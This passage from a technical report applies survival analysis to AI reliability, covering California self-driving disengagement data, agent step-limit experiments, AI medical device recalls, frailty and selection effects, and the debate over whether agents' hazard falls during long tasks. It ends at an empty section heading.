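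The other accurate projection had a short horizon and a steady hazard. *Incorporating a Shortened Long-Term Effectiveness End Point Into Catheter Ablation Trials* pools four studies of a procedure for abnormal heart rhythms. A straight-line projection from month 6 to month 12 gave a success rate of 72.5%, and the observed rate was 71.0%. Errors in the individual studies ranged from −3.6 to +0.3 percentage points. This was an easy case because a straight line matched the pooled curve over those months.

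*Dangerous projections*, an article from the pharmaceutical services company Cencora, describes an analysis of recent cancer trials that its team presented in 2025. The team cut the trial records back to between 20% and 70% of events and fitted five standard curves. Most curves came within 2.5% of the observed average when fitted to mature data, but projections from the shortened records were off by up to 60%. The generalized gamma curve became increasingly unstable as censoring rose.

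Longer follow-up usually comes with more events, so their effects are hard to separate, but the Swedish data help somewhat. A projection from a two-year record was off by 67 points even though the record included hundreds of deaths. Chen and colleagues also cite a simulation by Kearns in which the length of follow-up mattered more than the number of patients. In the example fleet, too, doubling the window narrowed the interval more than doubling the number of deployments did.

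A settled hazard matters more than either, but it is also the condition an operator is least able to verify. In the pertuzumab simulation, the 52-year estimate was good when 7% of patients had had an event, provided the hazard was constant and the analyst fitted a constant hazard. In the breast cancer and melanoma cohorts, at least some standard models fitted to the first two years predicted the next eight poorly.

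### From patients to software

The effects of short windows and few events carry over to software, because they come from the likelihood and apply to any kind of failure, but the errors may differ in size and direction.

Medical forecasters can use tables, available for every country, of how death rates rise with age. Chen and colleagues also fitted models to the extra risk due to cancer and added the general population's death rates afterwards. With this change, the GG's lifetime projections from ten years of data came within a year of observed life expectancy in 13 of 15 cohorts, up from 5. It helped because most of the cohorts' overall hazards rose briefly after diagnosis, fell, and then rose again as the patients aged. A GG hazard can't change direction twice, but it could follow the cancer part well enough once the tables supplied the final rise. AI operators have no comparable table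 of how often agents fail in their third year of service.

The medical outcomes are also unusually well recorded. Death is easy to identify, and the Swedish registry captures more than 96% of cancer cases, while incident logs are rarely that complete.

An unchanged AI model doesn't deteriorate the way a patient does with age or a spreading tumor. If incidents come from a steady stream of similar tasks, a roughly constant hazard is therefore more plausible for an AI agent than for a cancer patient, and the exponential's 99% in the simulation becomes relevant. But the operator would need grounds for believing that the tasks, users and system will stay the same for three years, and a good fit to the first 90 days doesn't provide them.

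## Do records of AI failures meet the assumptions?

An operator who wants to fit a GG or a GF to AI incidents needs a record with these features:

- a definition of an incident that stays the same throughout,
- a starting time for every deployment,
- a measure of exposure,
- a report of every incident, dated to when it happened, and
- deployments that leave observation only for reasons unrelated to their risk.

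No public record of AI systems in service appears to have all five. One of the most detailed comes from self-driving cars in California.

### The California disengagement data

Until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement occurs when a vehicle leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the test driver needs to take over. Reports for the period before December 2017 give only monthly totals. Later reports give the date of each disengagement and each vehicle's monthly mileage.

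In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analyzed the first two years of dated reports, from December 2017 to November 2019, for the four companies that had tested most extensively. Hong and Meeker, two of the four authors, also worked on the transformer study.

| Company | Vehicles | Active months per vehicle | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
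|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 12.6 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 6.8 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 7.8 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 8.8 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 |

The 482 vehicles had 479 disengagements in 4.28 million miles. Waymo's vehicles averaged 1.8 disengagements each, so a model of only each vehicle's first disengagement would leave out much of the record.

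### A model for repeated incidents

A vehicle that disengages usually goes back on the road and may disengage again. Hong and colleagues therefore used a non-homogeneous Poisson process, a standard model for repeated events whose rate changes over time. The rate for vehicle i on day t is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the vehicle's mileage that day, in thousands, and λ₀(t) is the baseline, the expected number of disengagements per thousand miles. A parked vehicle has xᵢ(t) = 0 and adds nothing. The number of disengagements in any period follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to λᵢ(t) added up over that period.

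The log-likelihood is the sum of log λᵢ(t) over all disengagements, minus the expected total under the model. With a constant baseline, the best estimate is again disengagements divided by exposure, which for Zoox is 58/97.78, or 0.593 per thousand miles.

The model assumes that a disengagement leaves the future rate unchanged. A renewal process instead assumes that each restart makes the system as good as new, in which case a GG distribution could describe the gaps between incidents. In a third kind of model, one failure can make others more likely. Pan and colleagues describe a simulated driving system in which errors in one perception module raised the error rate in others, and models that treated the modules as independent fitted worse.

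An analyst could use a GG or GF hazard as the baseline λ₀(t). Hong and colleagues instead compared three curves from software reliability with a spline:

- In the Musa–Okumoto model, λ₀(t) = θ₂/(1 + θ₁θ₂t). The rate eventually falls as 1/t, and the expected total grows without limit.
- In the Gompertz model, the expected total by time t, at a thousand miles a day, is θ₁(θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃), where θ₂ and θ₃ are below 1. The total levels off.
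- In the Weibull model, the expected total is θ₁[1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)], which also levels off.

These Gompertz and Weibull curves describe a count of repeated events, so they differ from the survival models of the same names. If the total levels off, a vehicle would have only finitely many disengagements however long it drove. Under Waymo's fitted Gompertz curve, a vehicle driving 1,000 miles every day would have about 60 disengagements in the first two years and 26 in all the years after.

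Waymo's record can't show whether that is true. The Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto models had nearly the same AIC (2,769.70 and 2,769.78), but their long-run rates differ widely. Over the next three years, from day 730 to day 1,825, the fitted Gompertz curve falls by more than 90%, while no Musa–Okumoto curve can fall by more than 60%. The spline's AIC was 13 points lower than either, so Waymo's rate probably had ups and downs that the smooth curves missed.

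The best parametric model was Gompertz for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and a Musa–Okumoto curve that reduced to a constant rate for Zoox. Pony AI appeared to improve very fast, with its fitted rate falling from about 10 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove about ten miles a day.

### Waymo's decline after allowing for extra variation

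Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same data more simply. They totaled each company's disengagements by month and fitted a Poisson model in which the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. Under a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. To test this, they divided the squared difference between each month's observed and expected counts by the expected count, then averaged the results, adjusting for the number of fitted parameters. This average, φ, should be close to 1. If it is larger, the counts vary more than a Poisson model allows, which is called overdispersion, and the standard errors need to be multiplied by √φ.

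| Company | φ | Monthly change in log rate | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo's uncorrected standard error was 0.011, which made its decline of about 2% a month look weakly significant. With the corrected error, the decline is not distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for the change over the two years runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear declines.

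The extra variation seems to lie more between months than between vehicles. Hong and colleagues tested for frailty, meaning that some vehicles are persistently more failure-prone than others, and found almost none. Pan and colleagues suggest clustered months, changes in the fleet and a changing mix of routes as possible causes. Any of these would affect many vehicles in the same month, so the 123 vehicles provide less evidence than 123 independent vehicles would.

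Data from the following year provide a check on the fitted curves. The Robot Report gives the mileage and miles per disengagement for December 2019 to November 2020, which imply 21 disengagements for Waymo and 27 for Cruise. If the miles were spread evenly over the year, the Gompertz curves would have projected about 25 for Waymo and 20 for Cruise, while continuing each company's two-year average would have given 52 and 93.

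Those projections are good, but they cover a period only half as long as the data and depend on knowing the year's mileage. They are also projections of reported disengagements, which are an uncertain measure of failure.

### Is a disengagement a failure?

Pan and colleagues call the disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" because what enters the record depends on a person's decision. A cautious test driver may take over before a difficult junction, causing a disengagement when nothing has gone wrong, while a driver who fails to notice a dangerous maneuver causes none.

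Companies have also applied the rule differently. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the measure "a messy statistic" because teams report different things. The California DMV said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

Even one company's trend can be hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reports that Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have become worse, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could also explain the drop.

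California has now dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights." The DMV announced the replacement rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies with testing permits must now report:

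- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably,
- immobilizations of driverless vehicles,
- hard braking, defined as a loss of at least 3 meters per second at a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, and
- the miles each vehicle drives in autonomous mode.

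They must also give the state the crash reports they file with the federal government. An analyst can combine these with monthly mileage to calculate crash rates from matching crash counts and miles.

The braking rule is the clearest of the four incident definitions because an instrument can apply it without human judgment, but it also counts a car that brakes hard to avoid a child. The California DMV rules require details of system failures, including the time, place and cause, but not the vehicle's identification number. An analyst could use these reports to model a company's failures per mile, but not the time to each vehicle's first failure.

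The new reports will take years to become useful for long projections. The state approved the rules on April 28, 2026, and these four reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, so in early December 2026 the new series covered at most a little over three months.

### Agent runs with a fixed step limit

Experiments on language-model agents can meet the statistical conditions much better, because the researcher decides when observation ends. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. Across eight models, agents took the smaller reward in 14,025 of 84,540 trials, about one in six.

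The remaining runs are all right-censored at step 20, so censoring is unrelated to risk. Exposure is the number of steps, and the software records every choice.

The shape of the hazard differed greatly between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a logistic model with a separate level for each step, so they didn't need to assume a shape. But such a model gives no estimate for step 21.

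The prompt also mattered. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of giving in at any step by 8.65, compared with an adult persona. A projection from one mix of prompts to another could therefore be badly wrong even with perfect records. Bogdanov and colleagues say that their controlled setting is not a proxy for full deployment.

Step limits give less clean data when agents do ordinary work, because runs also end when the agent finishes its task. Suppose 50 of 100 runs finish successfully at step 10, and 10 of the other 50 then fail by step 20. Treating the successes as censored gives a Kaplan–Meier failure probability of 20%, although only 10% of runs failed. The 20% estimate applies to tasks that never end early. To estimate the share of tasks that fail, the analyst should treat completion as a competing outcome, which rules out a later failure in the same run.

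### Service outages and collections of incidents

Language model providers keep detailed outage logs but publish little from them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) studies one provider's service from April to June 2025, a period almost exactly as long as the example fleet's window. It includes only incidents that staff rated at severity 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4, so the count depends on how staff rate incidents. If they start rating a familiar fault 3 instead of 2.5, it drops out of the data and the service appears more reliable.

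A single service counts as one deployment with many incidents. Researchers can use its log to model repeated events, but not to estimate how failure times vary between customers.

Other collections cover more systems but don't include exposure data. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) assembled 150 incidents, 97 from public reports on open-source projects and 53 from companies. It included only incidents with a documented root cause, so unexplained failures are missing. Retrieval, the step that looks up documents for a model, accounts for 38 of the 150 incidents, but without exposure data this count can't show how often retrieval fails.

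Public incident databases also lack denominators, so a rise in incidents may reflect only a growing number of deployments. Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify causes but decline to calculate rates from them. They want registries to publish the number of systems in use, along with their hours of work or tool calls.

### Recalls of medical devices

American records of AI-enabled medical devices cover several years and have a clear starting time, the date the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the device for sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled at least once. The share with no recall was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five.

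These figures allow a rough test of projection. If the first year's hazard had stayed constant, 15.9% of devices would have had a recall within five years, about twice the actual 8.2%. A Weibull curve through the one-year and three-year figures gives 8.7% at five years. As with the cancer patients, a flexible curve was useful once it had a few years of data, although here it had to project only two years ahead.

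A recall is an action by a company or regulator, and it concerns a product rather than an installed copy. A fault may affect patients for months before anyone recalls the device, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device than in one used in only a few clinics. Recall records also do not measure how much each device is used.

The same study reports that 43.4% of recalls came within a year of clearance, and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* gives a median delay of 1.2 years for 43 recalled devices. Both figures make recalls look earlier than they are, because later recalls of recently cleared devices aren't in the data yet. The recall-free percentages are better for projection because they also include devices without recalls.

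### How a flawed record distorts the projection

Small errors in a record can greatly change the three-year estimate because they change the apparent shape of the hazard. In the cases below, the example fleet has a constant hazard. Its complete record contains 20 incidents in each half of the 90 days and gives a three-year probability of 64%. Each case fits a Weibull model to a flawed version of that record.

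Suppose that 100 customers switch off their agents on day 45 after near misses, and that these deployments would have had 10 of the 20 incidents in the second half. The record then has 20 incidents in the first half and only 10 in the second. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for day 90 drops from 8% to 6.5%, the fitted shape is 0.89, and the three-year probability is 47%. An operator can't tell from the record how many of the 100 would have had an incident, so the true 90-day share could be anywhere from 6%, if none would have, to 26%, if all would have. An operator who can't follow up such customers should report that range.

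Self-driving companies have lost observation time in this way. According to an account quoted in a California State Assembly document, the DMV revoked Pony AI's permit after a test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Revoking a permit after one vehicle's crash ends observation of every vehicle under that permit. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard." The ban followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Later data on Waymo's cars in California will contain no freeway driving, so a lower incident rate might reflect only the change of roads.

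Vehicles can also drop out of the data because they are doing well. California never required disengagement reports for commercial operations under a deployment permit. If a company moved its best vehicles from testing to commercial service, only the weaker ones would remain in the disengagement data, and the projected rate would be too high.

Late reports can distort the shape of the estimated hazard in either direction. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents and found that 19 had triggered no alert and were discovered through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. The median detection time was 2 hours for infrastructure failures but 30 days for failures in how a system was evaluated.

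If every incident in the example fleet takes 30 days to discover, the operator knows of only about 27 by day 90, all from the first 60 days. Dating them by when they happened gives a falling hazard, with a shape of 0.72 and a three-year probability of 29%. If the operator instead dates them by when they were found, they all fall between days 30 and 90, so the hazard appears to rise steeply, with a shape of about 2.3 and a three-year probability above 99.9%. The operator can avoid both errors by ending the analysis at day 60, the last day for which reports are complete. This gives 64% again, but from a third fewer incidents.

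Incidents that never enter the record are harder to deal with. If the operator misses a random half of all incidents throughout the window, the fitted shape stays the same but the three-year probability falls to 39%. Suppose instead that the monitoring software catches half the incidents in the first 45 days and all of them after an upgrade. The record then has 10 incidents followed by 20, the fitted shape is 1.32, and the three-year probability is 81%, so better detection makes a stable system look as if it is wearing out. Repeating a test with planted failures during the window would show how the detection rate changed.

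In the last example, some deployments have repeated incidents. Suppose 40 of the 500 deployments have a first incident, and 10 of those have five more each while engineers look for the cause. That makes 90 incidents in 45,000 deployment-days, or 0.0020 per deployment-day. An analysis of first incidents still gives 0.00093, which is correct for estimating the chance that a deployment has any incident but is less than half the rate at which the support team gets calls.

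Treating the 90 as independent is a different mistake, which understates the standard error of the count. If they were independent, the standard error would be √90, or about 9.5, which is 11% of the count. But they arrived in 40 groups, 30 of size one and 10 of size six. The standard error is therefore the square root of the sum of the squared group sizes, √(30 × 1² + 10 × 6²), or about 20. This is 22% of the count, twice what the simple Poisson model gives.

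### How the records compare

No published study appears to have fitted a GG or a GF to incidents from deployed AI systems. The closest work uses other curves, such as accelerated failure time models for multi-turn conversations and software-reliability curves for self-driving cars. The hard-drive study by Amer and Long does use the GG, and its records give each drive's age when observation began and ended, and whether the drive failed. An AI operator could record the same three things for every deployment, along with how much the system was used during observation.

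In the table, "partly" means that an analyst could use the record for that purpose after making an assumption the data can't confirm. Only the experimental agent runs meet every condition, and they last 20 steps.

| Record | Fixed definition | Starting time | Exposure | Complete reporting | Censoring unrelated to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagements, 2017–2019 | Partly: depends on drivers and companies | Partly: calendar dates, not time since first use | Yes: monthly miles | Partly: companies report on themselves | Unknown: no reasons for inactive months |
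| California's new reports, 2026 | Yes for hard braking, partly for system failures | Partly: calendar dates | Yes: monthly miles | Too early to tell | No: the DMV can restrict risky vehicles |
| Agent runs with a step limit | Yes | Yes | Yes: steps | Yes | Yes |
| Outages of one language-model service | Partly: staff assign severity | Partly: calendar dates | Partly: days of service | No: selected severities only | Yes: fixed three months |
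| Recalls of AI medical devices | Partly: a decision, not a failure | Yes: clearance date | No | Partly: some faults lead to no recall | Unknown: devices may go out of use |
| Incident databases and case collections | No: criteria vary | No | No | No | No: systems without incidents are absent |

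## Does a falling failure rate mean the system is getting safer?

The incident rate can fall during the monitoring window even when no deployment becomes more reliable with age, because some deployments are more failure-prone than others. The failure-prone ones tend to have their first incident early, and the hazard is calculated only from deployments that have not yet had one, so reliable deployments make up more and more of that group. Statisticians call this effect selection. A deployment's frailty is the unobserved multiplier that makes its hazard higher or lower than another's.

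### Two groups that never change

Suppose 250 of a fleet's 500 deployments have a constant hazard of 0.002 per day and the other 250 have a constant hazard of 0.0002, and the operator doesn't know which are which. The pooled hazard is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the deployments that have not yet had an incident.

| Day | Failure-prone, incident-free | Reliable, incident-free | Pooled hazard per day |
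|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 0.0011 |
| 90 | 209 | 246 | 0.0010 |
| 365 | 120 | 232 | 0.0008 |
| 1,095 | 28 | 201 | 0.0004 |

A 90-day record would barely show the decline. It would contain about 46 first incidents, with 24 in the first 45 days, compared with 23 under a constant hazard with the same total. An operator who fitted a constant hazard would project that 69% of deployments have a first incident within three years, while the true figure is 54%.

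Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, use the same two-group calculation to question several familiar patterns. Released prisoners reoffend less often the longer they have been out, but this may be because some have reformed and others never will, with each group's rate constant. Early machine failures may all come from a defective batch. An engineer who stopped watching soon enough would see only a falling pooled failure rate, even though no machine's own risk was declining.

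*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted in 2000) describes this in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled failure times seemed to show a falling rate, but each airplane had a constant rate, and the rates differed between airplanes.

Selection can even hide a rising hazard. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, derive the condition for two groups. If the groups have hazards h₁ and h₂ and make up shares π and 1 − π of the survivors, then

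slope of pooled hazard = average slope within groups − π(1 − π)(h₁ − h₂)².

In the two-group version of the example fleet, the last term lowers the pooled hazard by about 0.00007 over 90 days. Every deployment's own hazard could rise by 0.00005 in that time, a 25% increase for the reliable ones, and the pooled hazard would still fall slightly. Gurland and Sethuraman also consider a population in which 70% of the units wear out, with a Weibull shape of 1.5, and the other 30% have a low constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall while about half of the units that wear out are still working.

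A good fit therefore doesn't show why the failure rate is falling. The log-logistic curve with shape 1 fits the example fleet about as well as a constant hazard does. Exactly the same curve would result if each deployment had its own constant hazard and those hazards were exponentially distributed across the fleet.

Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an operator assigns human review at random to half of 1,000 such deployments, and review halves the hazard of the failure-prone ones but does nothing for the reliable ones. At launch, the reviewed group's hazard is 0.0006, against 0.0011 for the other group. After three years it is slightly higher than the other group's, 0.00044 against 0.00042, because 84 failure-prone deployments are still incident-free with review and only 28 without it. Review still halves the hazard of the failure-prone deployments, and 43% of the reviewed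 group have had an incident by then, against 54% of the other group. Vaupel and Yashin warn that an experimenter who looked only at the hazards might conclude that such a treatment wears off. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* makes the same point about regression, where a constant effect can appear to change over time if the model omits important covariates. A difference in shape between the fitted hazards of two versions of an AI system may be due entirely to such omissions.

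### The dispute over agents' time horizons

Researchers have recently argued over whether AI agents' hazard falls during a task. Their data come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve two parameters, the 50% horizon h and a slope β. With β suitably scaled, the success rate on tasks of length t is

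S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the log-logistic survival curve, so completing a task can be read as "surviving" it. But t is the time a human would need for the task, not the time the agent spends running. The data also contain only the final outcome of each run, so they don't show when the agent went wrong.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence merely suggestive and offered the constant hazard as a baseline for measuring departures.

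*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard, it would be about a third. A Weibull curve with the reported ratio has a shape of 0.70.

In *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton interpreted a shape below 1 as a hazard that falls during a task, so an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part, and suggested that humans are better at correcting their errors. Better models had lower hazards overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value. Hamilton also warned that long tasks tend to be difficult, so the data don't separate length from difficulty.

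Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. This change matters most when high reliability is required. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 1.7 minutes, while a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 gives about six seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's log-logistic for another seven, so the fit doesn't settle which curve to use. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic's.

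### Why the curve cannot show a declining hazard

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the curve compares tasks that may differ in difficulty as well as length. Ord mentioned this problem in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao works out its extent.

In Zhao's model, each task has a frailty Z, which represents its difficulty and is the same in every run. The cumulative hazard over a task of length t is Z(t/s)^k, where s sets the time scale and k is the Weibull shape within a task. The hazard rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The chance of completing a task is exp(−Z(t/s)^k), and averaging this over all tasks of length t gives the curve S(t). The distribution of Z can take any form, but it must be the same for short and long tasks.

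Zhao proves that if S(t) is a Weibull curve with shape κ, the shape within tasks can be any k at or above κ, but none below it. The same holds for the log-logistic curve, with β in place of κ. The lower limit exists because, as tasks get shorter, the share that fails in a mixture of tasks with shape k can't shrink faster than t^k unless the tasks never fail. There is no upper limit because more variation between tasks can always flatten a steeper curve.

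A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task might be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for the leading models. Collecting more tasks wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because they produce exactly the same curve.

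The simulation depends on a very uneven distribution of difficulty. For a log-logistic curve, any k above β requires a frailty with an infinite mean. In practice, this means there is a minority of tasks, some of them short, that the agent almost never completes. That seems plausible for a benchmark. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases an agent's repeated runs on a METR task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

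### What a second run adds

Repeated runs help because they share the task's difficulty. If two runs of a task are independent given its Z, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. Averaged over tasks of length t, this is

average of exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = average of exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

The probability that two runs both succeed therefore equals the probability that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If each unit on the task-length axis is a doubling, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. Succeeding twice on one-hour tasks is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task if the hazard is constant (k = 1), and as hard as succeeding once on an 85-minute task if k = 2.

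For example, suppose a log-logistic curve has β = 0.8. At the 50% horizon, both runs succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1, and 43% if k is 2. The runs agree more often when k is higher because more of the variation must then come from the tasks.

Anything else that makes runs have the same outcome also affects the estimate of k. If two runs launched together fail because of the same server fault, the estimate will be too high. Zhao therefore repeats the comparison using only runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart.

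### Are the first steps harder in a longer task?

Even a correct estimate of k describes the hazard within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Suppose an agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks. It may get through the first hour of a two-hour task 60% of the time and then fail more often in the second. Or its hazard may be constant throughout the two-hour task but higher than in one-hour tasks, so that it gets through the first hour only 55% of the time. The final outcomes are the same in both cases. Zhao proves that whenever such outcomes are compatible with the prefix assumption, no analysis of them can show that the assumption is false.

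To test the assumption, Zhao built a task in which every step can be checked. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and the model repeatedly multiplies by one coefficient and adds another. The 24-step version is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Each of the four experiments used 100 new instances, each run eight times at each length. Zhao fixed the design and main analysis before seeing the results, but did not register the plans with an outside registry.

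The table shows how much less often runs got the common first steps right when the task was twice as long. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

| Experiment | Model and settings | Lengths | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
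| Replication | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b, recommended settings | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed in every test. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right in the short version of the task, compared with 573 of 800 in the long version. In the replication with recommended settings, among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% went wrong in the next six steps when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

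Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while still asking for 24 values lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for all 48 values made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more values also contributed. Some of that model's long runs gave no readable answer, but counting those runs as correct would still leave a drop of at least 22.8 points.

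The hazard also rose within runs. If it had accumulated no faster in the second half of a 48-step run than in the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was on average 49.5 percentage points below that square, so at least some instances became more error-prone in the second half. This comparison uses checkpoints within the same runs and doesn't need the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

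Estimates from final outcomes exaggerated the rise. In the replication at temperature 1, Zhao's method estimated a shape of 5.2 from final outcomes and 3.6 from checkpoints within runs. Arithmetic on lists is very different from agents' ordinary work, so the gap may not be the same size there, but the experiments show that the assumption can't be taken for granted.

### METR's runs reanalyzed

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model's interval for k was entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs gave no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks.

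For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely above 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table gives the number of such intervals.

| Runs used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

With pairs from different batches, the estimate of k is 3.3 for GPT-5 in the older release (interval 1.9 to 8.1) and 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release (interval 0.95 to 3.6, which includes a constant hazard). The last row of the table shows a serious weakness. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when the analysis leaves out tasks whose human times are only estimates, and Zhao hasn't identified why.

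*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it also uses repeated runs of METR's tasks, estimates the distribution of difficulty without assuming its form, and finds corrected Weibull shapes above 1. It states that the data can't test its assumption that difficulty doesn't depend on length. Zhao applied its estimator to the list task with recommended settings and got a shape of 7.45 from final outcomes and 4.20 from checkpoints, but the estimator had also tended to overestimate the shape in synthetic checks.

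A Weibull shape parameter k below 1 therefore doesn't show that the hazard falls within tasks. The evidence that the hazard rises is weaker, because a k above 1 could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Either way, a time-horizon curve isn't a good reason for an operator to relax supervision late in a run.

### What the cause changes for a fleet

If new deployments come from the same mix as the old ones, the cause of a falling hazard doesn't affect the projection. In the two-group fleet, 500 new deployments would have about 46 first incidents in 90 days, just as the original 500 did.

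If the operator treats the decline as an improvement in the system itself, they will underestimate first incidents in new deployments. After three years, the pooled hazard is 0.0004 per day. Applying that rate to 500 new deployments gives a forecast of 19 first incidents in 90 days. The expected number is 46, because the new group again includes its full share of failure-prone deployments.

The cause of a falling failure rate also matters when the mix of customers changes. The next 500 customers will have about 82 first incidents in 90 days if they all resemble the failure-prone half, but about 9 if they all resemble the reliable half. If every deployment were alike and had a hazard that fell with age, the figure would be 46 whoever the customers were. An operator expanding from internal document search to handling payments, for example, can't assume that the old curve still applies.

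Selection also affects decisions about existing deployments. An operator might stop human review for every deployment that has gone a year without an incident. In the two-group fleet, about a third of those deployments are still failure-prone, with a hazard of 0.002 per day.

If the operator returns deployments to service after an incident, the support team won't see the number of incidents fall. Counting repeat incidents, the two-group fleet produces about 50 every 90 days in both the first year and the third. The total falls only if the operator retires deployments that fail. The fleet in service then becomes safer, although no individual deployment has improved.

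### Telling the causes apart

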